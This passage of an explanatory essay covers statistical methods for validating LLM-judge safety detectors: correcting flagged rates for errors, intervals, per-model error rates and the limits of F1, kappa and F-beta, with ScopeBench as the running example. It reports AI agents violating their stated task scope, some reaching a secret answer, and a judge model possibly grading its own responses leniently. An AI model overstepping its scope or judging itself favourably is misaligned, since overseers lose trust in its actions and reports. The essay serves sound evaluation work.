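flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + true rate × (recall + specificity − 1)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J, the share of violations that the detector flags minus the share of clean records that it flags. If J is 0, the detector flags violations and clean records equally often, so the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

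False alarms raise the flagged rate and misses lower it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the flagged rate is too high whenever the true rate is below f / (f + m), where f is the false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate (one minus recall). A detector that wrongly flags 9.5% of clean records and misses 10% of violations would overstate any true rate below about 49%.

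A detector with very poor recall can understate the violation rate instead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a detector with recall of only about 20% for failures in agents that handle transactions. If such a detector raised no false alarms, a flagged rate of 2% would mean a true rate of 10%. The study concludes that when a detector like this flags nothing, its 0% rate can't put an upper limit on the true rate without human labels.

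### The correction for Claude Opus 4.8

Caldwell and colleagues apply the correction to each of their eight models. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 180 records under a stated scope. The script proved violations in 17 of them (9.4%), and the detector flagged 37 of the other 163 (22.7%). Without the correction, the total is 54 violations, so adherence (the share of records that stayed within scope) is 70.0%.

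Only the 163 records that the detector judged need correcting. With recall of 100% and the weighted specificity of 90.5%, their violation rate is:

(0.227 + 0.905 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.905 − 1) = 0.132 ÷ 0.905 = 0.146

This is about 24 violations instead of 37. Adding the 17 proven ones gives about 41 out of 180, and adherence rises to 77.4%.

When recall is 100%, the corrected adherence is the uncorrected adherence divided by the specificity. Using the same specificity for every model therefore can't change their order, but widens the gaps between them by about a tenth.

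The formula must use the weighted specificity. With the raw sample's 78%, it would estimate fewer than two violations among Opus's 37 flagged records, but six of those records contain the secret answer and are certain violations.

The result for another model, Trinity Large Thinking, shows a weakness of the method. The detector flagged 16 of the model's 172 remaining records, or 9.3%. This is slightly below the 9.5% false-alarm rate, so the formula gives a negative violation rate, which the researchers raise to zero. The correction therefore treats all 16 flags as false alarms, even though the expert confirmed 72% of flags overall. All 16 may be false alarms, but it seems more likely that the detector's false-alarm rate on this model was a little lower than average.

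Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, warn that the correction often produces negative rates in COVID-19 surveys. They also object to treating recall and specificity as known when both are estimates. Caldwell and colleagues do include the audit's uncertainty:

| Claude Opus 4.8 | Adherence | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 70.0% | 57.2% to 81.7% | 24.5 points |
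| Corrected | 77.4% | 63.2% to 90.8% | 27.6 points |

Most of the extra width comes from the rescaling. Just dividing both ends of the first interval by 0.905 gives 63.2% to 90.3%. The audit's uncertainty adds little here because Opus's results vary so much among the 30 tasks. With thousands of tasks, the audit would be the main source of uncertainty.

The correction also assumes a recall of 100%, which was estimated from 50 unflagged records. If recall were 79%, the cautious lower limit calculated earlier, Opus's corrected adherence would be about 74%.

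### Intervals and the choice of what to label

Rogan and Gladen proposed an interval that allowed for estimated error rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly because it relies on a bell-curve approximation. Lee and colleagues use a later version. Let f be the flagged rate among n records, t the true rate, S the specificity and R the recall, estimated from c clean records and v violations that an expert has labelled. The variance of the corrected rate is roughly:

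[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × S(1 − S)/c + t² × R(1 − R)/v] ÷ J²

The interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this, with its centre shifted slightly. Before calculating it, the researchers add invented successes and failures to each count, as Anglin does. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored the detector's errors almost never contained it, except at a few values.

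Running a detector is cheap, so n can be very large and the first term nearly disappears. The expert's labels then determine the width. When violations are rare, t² is close to 0 and (1 − t)² is close to 1, which means that uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about recall. Lee and colleagues turn this into a rule for dividing the labels:

clean records ÷ violations ≈ (1/f − 1) × √(false-alarm rate ÷ miss rate)

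If a detector flags 10% of records and its two error rates are equal, the best sample has nine clean records for every violation. Someone who mainly wants to measure recall would need many more violations.

The rule requires rough error rates, which Lee and colleagues estimate from a pilot of, for example, ten violations and ten clean records. When violations are rare, even finding ten means checking many records. The variance formula also assumes random samples of violations and of clean records, so ScopeBench's counts, which are stratified by verdict, can't be used in it directly.

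An expert could instead label a random sample of records and report the share that are violations, without using a detector. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbots' answers. None of the seven language-model judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from human labels alone.

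Whether the corrected rate has a lower variance than the human-only rate depends heavily on prevalence. For a detector with 100% recall and 90.5% specificity, the formula gives the corrected rate about half the variance of the human-only rate at 20% prevalence, but about ten times the variance at 1%. These figures assume that both rates use the same number of randomly chosen expert labels and that the number of detector verdicts is unlimited.

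Weighting the sample is simpler than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the labels come from the same records as the reported rate. For all 1,213 ScopeBench records, both methods give 238 violations, but weighting doesn't assume that the detector's error rates hold for other records. The correction is needed when the audit and the published rate cover different records, as they do for each separate ScopeBench model.

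### When error rates differ between systems

Caldwell and colleagues used one recall and one specificity for all eight models. Their audit includes only about six flagged records per model on average, too few to estimate separate values.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates measured on one model can give badly misleading results when they are used to correct another model's score. Language-model judges assessed whether the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, led to the right answer on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured only on Qwen's answers, Gemma appeared to be 33.0 points behind (95% interval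 19.4 to 49.3).

The judge had accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. When two systems share error rates, the false-alarm term cancels out of the comparison and leaves:

difference in corrected rates = difference in raw rates ÷ J

J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the correction multiplied a difference that already pointed the wrong way by about 2.6.

Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler also tried PPI++, which starts from the average human label for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce the uncertainty. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by 14 or 15 points.

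Fiedler recommends reporting recall, specificity and J for each system, and distrusting shared error rates if J differs. Shared error rates can still mislead when J is similar. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but correcting with shared error rates for the same judge gave a gap of 8.9 points between models whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points.

ScopeBench's J is 0.905, so dividing by it doesn't amplify differences much, but the order of models with close scores is still fragile. GLM 5.2 had an uncorrected adherence of 65.0% and GPT-5.4 mini 60.6%. If the detector's specificity were 95% on the first and 88% on the second, the corrected figures would be 68.4% and 68.9%, and the order would reverse. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 35.6 points apart, so their order is much less likely to reverse.

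Afrasyab's clinical study suggests that a detector's specificity can vary by far more than this. GPT-5.4-nano flagged more responses as unsafe than Claude Sonnet 5 did, by 54 percentage points on responses from Gemini 3.5 Flash but by only 4.7 points on responses from Grok 4.3. The clinicians had sided with Claude Sonnet 5 in the disputed cases they could judge, so most of the extra flags were probably false alarms, and there were far more of them on Gemini's responses than on Grok's.

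Applying the same recall and specificity to correct the rates of all four models would fail here. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.4-nano flagged 12.0% of Grok's responses. With the recall of 100% and specificity of 55% from the 72-item review, the formula gives Grok an unsafe rate of −60%, which is impossible. A specificity of 55% means that the detector wrongly flags 45% of safe responses, but it can't have done so for Grok if it flagged only 12% of Grok's responses in total.

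Impossible values like this are a useful warning. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected scores exceeded 100% because the researchers measured the judges' error rates on a full test set, while most of the scores were for easier subsets of it. Too few labels can also produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

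A detector's error rates can differ between prompts as well as between models. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then pressured them with different follow-up prompts. A detector marked answers that made unsupported claims. With a second language model as the reference, the detector's overall F1 was 92%, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% of 38 clean answers under one prompt to 33.3% of 21 under another. The differences between prompts were not statistically significant.

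A larger comparison on matched cases gives clearer evidence. A follow-up that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims over a neutral one by 9.3 points when measured with the detector, but by only 2.3 points when measured with the reference, with an interval that included zero. For another pair of prompts, Crayton corrected each prompt's rate separately, using 48 labelled answers per prompt. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Crayton therefore recommends labelling the same cases under both prompts and comparing those labels directly.

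### When only prevalence changes

Suppose an evaluator runs the ScopeBench detector on new records of the same kind, of which only 1% are violations. Recall and specificity may well stay the same, because each is measured on only one class of record, but precision, F1 and kappa will fall.

The detector would flag about 10.4% of the new records. Multiplying this by the audit's precision of 72% would give a violation rate of 7.5%, while the Rogan-Gladen correction would give the true rate of 1%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the corrected rate likewise stayed unbiased when prevalence differed between the labelled sample and the new data, but methods that reused the labelled sample's precision, or its average gap between judge and human, became biased.

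The correction is unbiased here but imprecise. The interval for ScopeBench's precision, 58% to 83%, corresponds to a specificity between about 86% and 94%. Over that range, the corrected rate for the new records runs from below zero to 4.7%. The audit would show that violations are uncommon, but not whether they occur in one record in 20 or one in 1,000.

### When the records themselves change

Recall and specificity are averages over the particular violations and clean records in a sample. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises doctors to treat them as stable properties of a test but acknowledges exceptions. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* emphasizes the exceptions more. Recall depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested, and specificity depends on what other conditions the patients without the disease have.

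Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. A test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower recall and higher specificity where the disease is rarer, according to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016). In practice, prevalence and the kind of case often change together.

Something similar could happen if an evaluator used the ScopeBench detector on routine work. Routine records might produce a lower false-alarm rate, as suggested earlier, but they might also contain subtler violations that are easier to miss, or violations outside web applications, which all 30 ScopeBench tasks involve. The audit provides no evidence of how well the detector would recognise such violations.

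A change in writing style can affect a detector's verdicts even if the violations stay the same. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language-model judges on pairs of responses that were identical except for an apology at the start of one. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the response with the apology as safer. When the paired responses came from two different models, adding the apology to one model's responses still shifted GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 percentage points in that model's favour.

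These judges date from 2024 and were choosing between two responses, so the size of the effect may not apply to current yes/no detectors. But if most of the safe responses in an audit sample contain an apology, a detector can agree with the expert by recognising apologies, and its agreement will drop on a model that doesn't apologise. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with humans were not necessarily less affected by apologies.

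*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports such a drop for attacks designed to make models produce harmful answers. Judges that had done well on one model's outputs did worse on other models' outputs, and many came close to random guessing.

### When to label a new sample

| What has changed | What the evaluator can reuse |
|---|---|
| Only prevalence | Recall and specificity, but not precision, F1 or kappa |
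| The detector's model, prompt or tools | The expert's labels, after running the new detector on the same records |
| The definition of a violation | The records, but an expert has to label them again |
| The systems, their prompts or the tasks | Nothing until a new expert sample shows that the error rates are similar |

Small edits to a detector's prompt belong in the second row. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" consistently produced higher harmful rates than prompts with equivalent wording such as "senior AI safety evaluator". The study has no human labels to compare against, so it doesn't show which wording was more accurate.

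Reusing the labels takes no expert time, but the evaluator has to keep the original sampling weights, because the old detector's verdicts determined which records the expert saw. If the developers have since adjusted the detector on those records, the evaluator needs a fresh sample to score it fairly.

It is often unclear which row applies. If the flagged rate rises from 10% to 15%, that alone doesn't show whether the systems are breaking the rules more often or the detector is raising more false alarms. Labelling a few dozen new flags can help. In the example with 1% prevalence, the expert should confirm about five of 50 flags if the old error rates still hold. If the expert confirms 25, the error rates have changed and the old correction no longer applies. A count near five is weaker evidence that the error rates are unchanged, because a detector that has started to miss a new kind of violation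 can still have the expected precision. Detecting those misses also requires new labels on unflagged records.

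## How should precision, recall, F1 and kappa be read together?

A hypothetical second detector reviews 100 records and makes 14 errors, the same number as the ScopeBench detector made in its audit sample. All 14 are misses instead of false alarms.

| | ScopeBench sample | Errors swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 36 | 36 |
| False alarms | 14 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 14 |
| Correct clearances | 50 | 50 |
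| Precision | 72% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 72% |
| F1 | 84% | 84% |
| Kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 |

If the counts of false alarms and misses are swapped, precision and recall trade places, but F1 and kappa stay the same. Silveira and Siqueira give the count formula for F1, in which false alarms and misses appear only as a sum. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) gives kappa in terms of the same four counts. False alarms and misses appear in its numerator only as a product, and swapping them reverses the order of the two terms added in the denominator. For ScopeBench, the denominator changes from 50 × 64 + 36 × 50 to 36 × 50 + 50 × 64.

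The two detectors would mislead an evaluator in opposite directions. The ScopeBench detector reports 50 violations in the sample where the expert found 36, which is 39% too high. The other detector reports 36 where the expert found 50, which is 28% too low, and its unflagged records contain 14 violations that nobody is likely to look for. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* uses kappa instead of F1, but neither metric would show whether a judge with a kappa of 0.56 misses dangerous responses or flags harmless ones.

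### What F1 hides

If a detector misses nothing, recall is 1 and the formula for F1 reduces to:

F1 = 2 × precision ÷ (1 + precision)

When recall is 100%, F1 contains the same information as precision but looks better. A precision of 72% gives an F1 of 84%, and a precision of 50% gives 67%.

A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and its precision equals the prevalence, p. Its F1 is therefore 2p ÷ (1 + p), which is 2% when 1% of records are violations and 67% when half of them are. Evaluators often build test sets with many violations so that they can measure recall, and flagging everything scores well on those sets.

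This happens on R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to decide whether stored agent records are unsafe and ranks them by F1. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 models on R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% of which are labelled unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could partly distinguish unsafe records from safe ones.

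F1 can't distinguish a detector that rarely flags safe records from one that flags almost everything. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B cleared only 4% of the safe records, yet its published scores imply a recall close to 100% and an F1 of about 0.70. The researchers recommend publishing the confusion matrix and not relying on F1 alone when correct clearances matter.

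This failure does show up in kappa. One detector Mohammadi tested flagged 397 of 400 records, including all 100 clean ones. Because 300 of the records contained faults, its F1 was 85.2%, almost the same as the 85.7% it would have scored by flagging all 400. Its kappa, calculated from the same counts, is −0.01.

F1 can also rise when a detector gets worse at recognising clean records. The ScopeBench detector had lower specificity on the earlier five-annotator set than in the later audit (65% against a weighted 90.5%), yet its F1 was higher (94% against 84%). Recall was 100% both times. F1 was higher on the earlier set because violations were much more common there.

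### Weighting misses more heavily

An evaluator who considers misses worse than false alarms can use F-beta, a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The effect of β is easier to see in the counts:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × correct flags ÷ [(1 + β²) × correct flags + β² × misses + false alarms]

This is F1 when β = 1 and F2 when β = 2. In the denominator of F2, each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm. The two detectors in the opening table therefore have different F2 scores, 93% for the one with 14 false alarms and 76% for the one with 14 misses.

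*RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting dangerous currents at beaches, reports F2 alongside F1 because missing a current is worse than an occasional false alarm. *RealVuln* (2026), which compares tools that look for security flaws in code, uses F3, which gives recall nine times the weight of precision. A tool that finds 90% of flaws with 30% precision has an F3 of 75%, compared with 42% for one that finds 40% with 90% precision. F1 reverses the order, at 45% and 55%. *RealVuln* also reports F1 and F2 so that readers who disagree with its weighting can rank the tools themselves.

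The weight in F-beta isn't quite a price, though. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two detectors on 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations:

| | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 20 | 45% | 60% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 36 | 47% | 52% |

Judge A catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation. Someone who thinks a miss is exactly four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore have no preference between the judges. F2 also uses a weight of four, yet it is clearly higher for Judge A because catching another violation both removes a miss and adds a correct flag, and both changes raise F-beta. If an evaluator can assign a weight to each type of error, it is simpler to add up the weighted errors. False alarms plus four times the misses comes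 to 213 for both judges.

F-beta also makes flagging everything look better. On R-Judge, flagging everything would give an F2 of 0.85, compared with about 0.6 for o3-mini. Reporting the always-flag score is therefore even more important with F-beta than with F1.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of recall and specificity. It doesn't depend on prevalence, and a detector that flags everything scores 0.5. They want to choose the detector that best ranks models by violation rate. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three detectors 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1. The simulated recalls and false-alarm rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, so many of the detectors were far too inaccurate to use, and balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among good detectors.

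For other purposes, balanced accuracy leaves out too much. Judge A scores higher on it, 0.81 to 0.75, even though two-thirds of Judge A's flags are wrong. A detector with 100% recall and 78% specificity also gets the same score as one with 78% recall and 100% specificity. When one detector misses more violations and the other raises more false alarms, the better choice depends on how the evaluator will use it. Collot and colleagues want a single number because a pair of numbers can leave it unclear which detector is better, but a single number hides this dependence.

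### A reading order

The four counts and the sampling design are best read before any of the measures. Readers can calculate every measure from the counts, including ones the researchers didn't report. For this reason, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to screening research papers with language models, recommends reporting a complete confusion matrix for every model, dataset and prompt. The sampling design determines whether the measures describe the full set or only the sample.

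Recall should be read next, along with its interval. People who act on flags will eventually discover the false alarms, but misses stay hidden unless somebody checks unflagged records. Recall can also be very uncertain, even when it is estimated at 100%.

Recall should also be read with the false-alarm rate. One of Mohammadi's detectors received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of inserted fault, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left that reply unchanged, so the detector couldn't have detected them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty records, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the matching fault-free records just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on matching fault-free records from recall, which gives zero here.

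*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also notes that a detector can have high recall but low precision if it flags many harmless records. Precision should therefore be read after recall, alongside the prevalence at which it was measured. Mohammadi's reply-only detector had a precision of about 85% on the test set, where three-quarters of the records contained faults. If only 5% of records contained faults, its precision would be 9%.

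F1 and kappa are useful for comparing several detectors on the same records, once the reader knows from precision and recall which errors each one makes. F1 should be well above the score of a detector that flags every record, and kappa should be well above zero. When violations are rare, F1 and kappa are nearly equal, so reporting both adds very little.

Some combinations of scores point to a particular problem:

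| Scores | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High recall, low precision, middling kappa | The detector flags too much | How many unflagged records the expert labelled |
| High precision, low recall, middling kappa | The detector misses violations, so its counts are too low | What the missed violations have in common |
| High agreement, kappa near zero | One label dominates, and detector and expert rarely agree on the other | How many violations both found |
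| High F1, kappa near zero | Violations are common and the detector flags almost everything | Specificity |
| High precision and recall in a balanced sample | The detector separates the two classes well, but its precision in use is unknown | Prevalence in the full set |

The MUSE detector fits the top row. For answers that fully comply with a harmful request, it has a raw recall of 94%, a precision of 58% and a kappa of 0.61. Wang and colleagues call it "sensitive but slightly overeager", although its weighted recall is only about 80%. The kappa may be middling partly because the distinction is difficult, since two people who labelled 50 of the answers reached a kappa of only 0.56 with each other.

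When agreement is high but kappa is near zero, the low kappa can be due to very few records. If a sample of 100 records contains one violation, and the detector misses it and raises one false alarm, agreement is 98% and kappa is −0.01. If the detector had made neither error, kappa would have been 1. The sample is too small to test the detector, so the low kappa doesn't show that the detector is useless.

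### When a paper reports only agreement

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on 195 everyday conversations in which a risk depends on something that happened earlier. In one, the user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to prepare tomatoes on it. The detector, Claude Opus 5.5, decides whether the model handled the risk safely. The researchers checked 300 randomly chosen records by hand and agreed with 269 of Claude's safety decisions, or 89.7%.

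The 31 disagreements are not broken down into false alarms and misses. The detector judged 57.4% of all responses safe, so it probably flagged about 128 of the 300 randomly sampled responses as unsafe. The table shows what different splits between false alarms and misses would mean.

| The 31 disagreements | Recall | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Unsafe responses, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
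| All false alarms | 100% | 76% | 86% | 0.78 | 32% |
| 16 false alarms, 15 misses | 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.79 | 42% |
| All misses | 81% | 100% | 89% | 0.80 | 53% |

F1 and kappa hardly change, so readers can estimate both even though the paper reports neither. But they can't work out recall or precision, or tell whether the average safety rate of 57.4% is about right or should be closer to 47% or 68%. One sentence giving the number of false alarms would have settled this.

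The split could also affect the comparison between models. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest safety rate, 92.65%, just ahead of GPT-6 Sol at 92.48%, but it was judging its own responses. We can't tell from the audit whether it judged them more leniently, because the sample averages only about 19 records per model and the researchers don't report agreement for each model. Large differences are much safer to rely on, such as the gap between these two models and the weakest, which scored below 3%.

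The 89.7% may also be slightly too high, because Deng and colleagues calculated it after inspecting the disagreements, and reconsidering only those cases can't lower agreement.

### What a validation should report

Medical researchers have reporting guidelines for both kinds of comparison described here. STARD-AI covers studies that compare an AI system's results with a reference, as an audit against an expert does. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a minimum set of criteria. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process, which added or changed 18 items from the 2015 STARD guideline.

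*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* includes most of what a reader of a safety audit needs. Researchers should report how they selected cases, who labelled them and with what experience, and whether the labellers could see the system's results. They should also give the full table of results against the reference, with confidence intervals, and explain how they handled missing or indeterminate results. Finally, they should state whether the condition is as common in the data as it would be in use, because readers need this to interpret precision.

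The 2011 Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) apply when people or systems label the same cases and nobody's labels are the reference. Under GRRAS, researchers should report the number of labellers, their training, and whether they worked independently. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) followed GRRAS, found that it lacked an item on how researchers define the reference diagnosis, and suggested adding one. In their study, three pathologists examined each case independently, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

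Neither guideline was written for language-model judges, and studies that use them need to report a few more details. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* asks researchers to report the exact model version, prompt and configuration, and to describe how they built and validated the judge, with the validation data kept separate from the study data. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether they estimated error rates separately for each model being evaluated.

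For a safety detector, a reasonable minimum is:

- the detector's model version, prompt and settings, and the definition of a violation
- the number of flagged and unflagged records in the full set, how many of each the expert labelled, and how the evaluator chose them
- who labelled the records, what they could see, and how they settled disagreements
- the four counts, and the number of records without a usable verdict or label
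- recall and precision with intervals, and the prevalence to which the precision applies
- whether the developers had used any of the records to build or adjust the detector

F1 and kappa are optional because readers can calculate them from the counts. For ScopeBench, all of this fits in one paragraph:

The detector (Claude Sonnet 5 at medium reasoning effort, with up to 30 tool calls and a task-specific rubric) reviewed 1,213 agent records and flagged 331 as scope violations. One domain expert labelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged records without seeing the detector's verdicts, the script's results or the names of the models. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations among the 50 unflagged records. Estimated recall is 100%, but the unflagged sample is consistent with a recall as low as 79%. Precision is 72% (95% interval 58% to 83%) at an estimated prevalence of 20%,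 and would be lower if violations were rarer. Weighted to the full set, specificity is 90.5%, F1 is 84% and kappa is 0.79. All 14 errors were false alarms, so the detector's count probably overstates the number of violations. The intervals assume that records are independent, although the records come from only 30 tasks. The sample is too small to estimate error rates for each model.

Caldwell and colleagues don't say whether they chose records at random within the flagged and unflagged groups, and both the weighted figures and the intervals depend on random selection.
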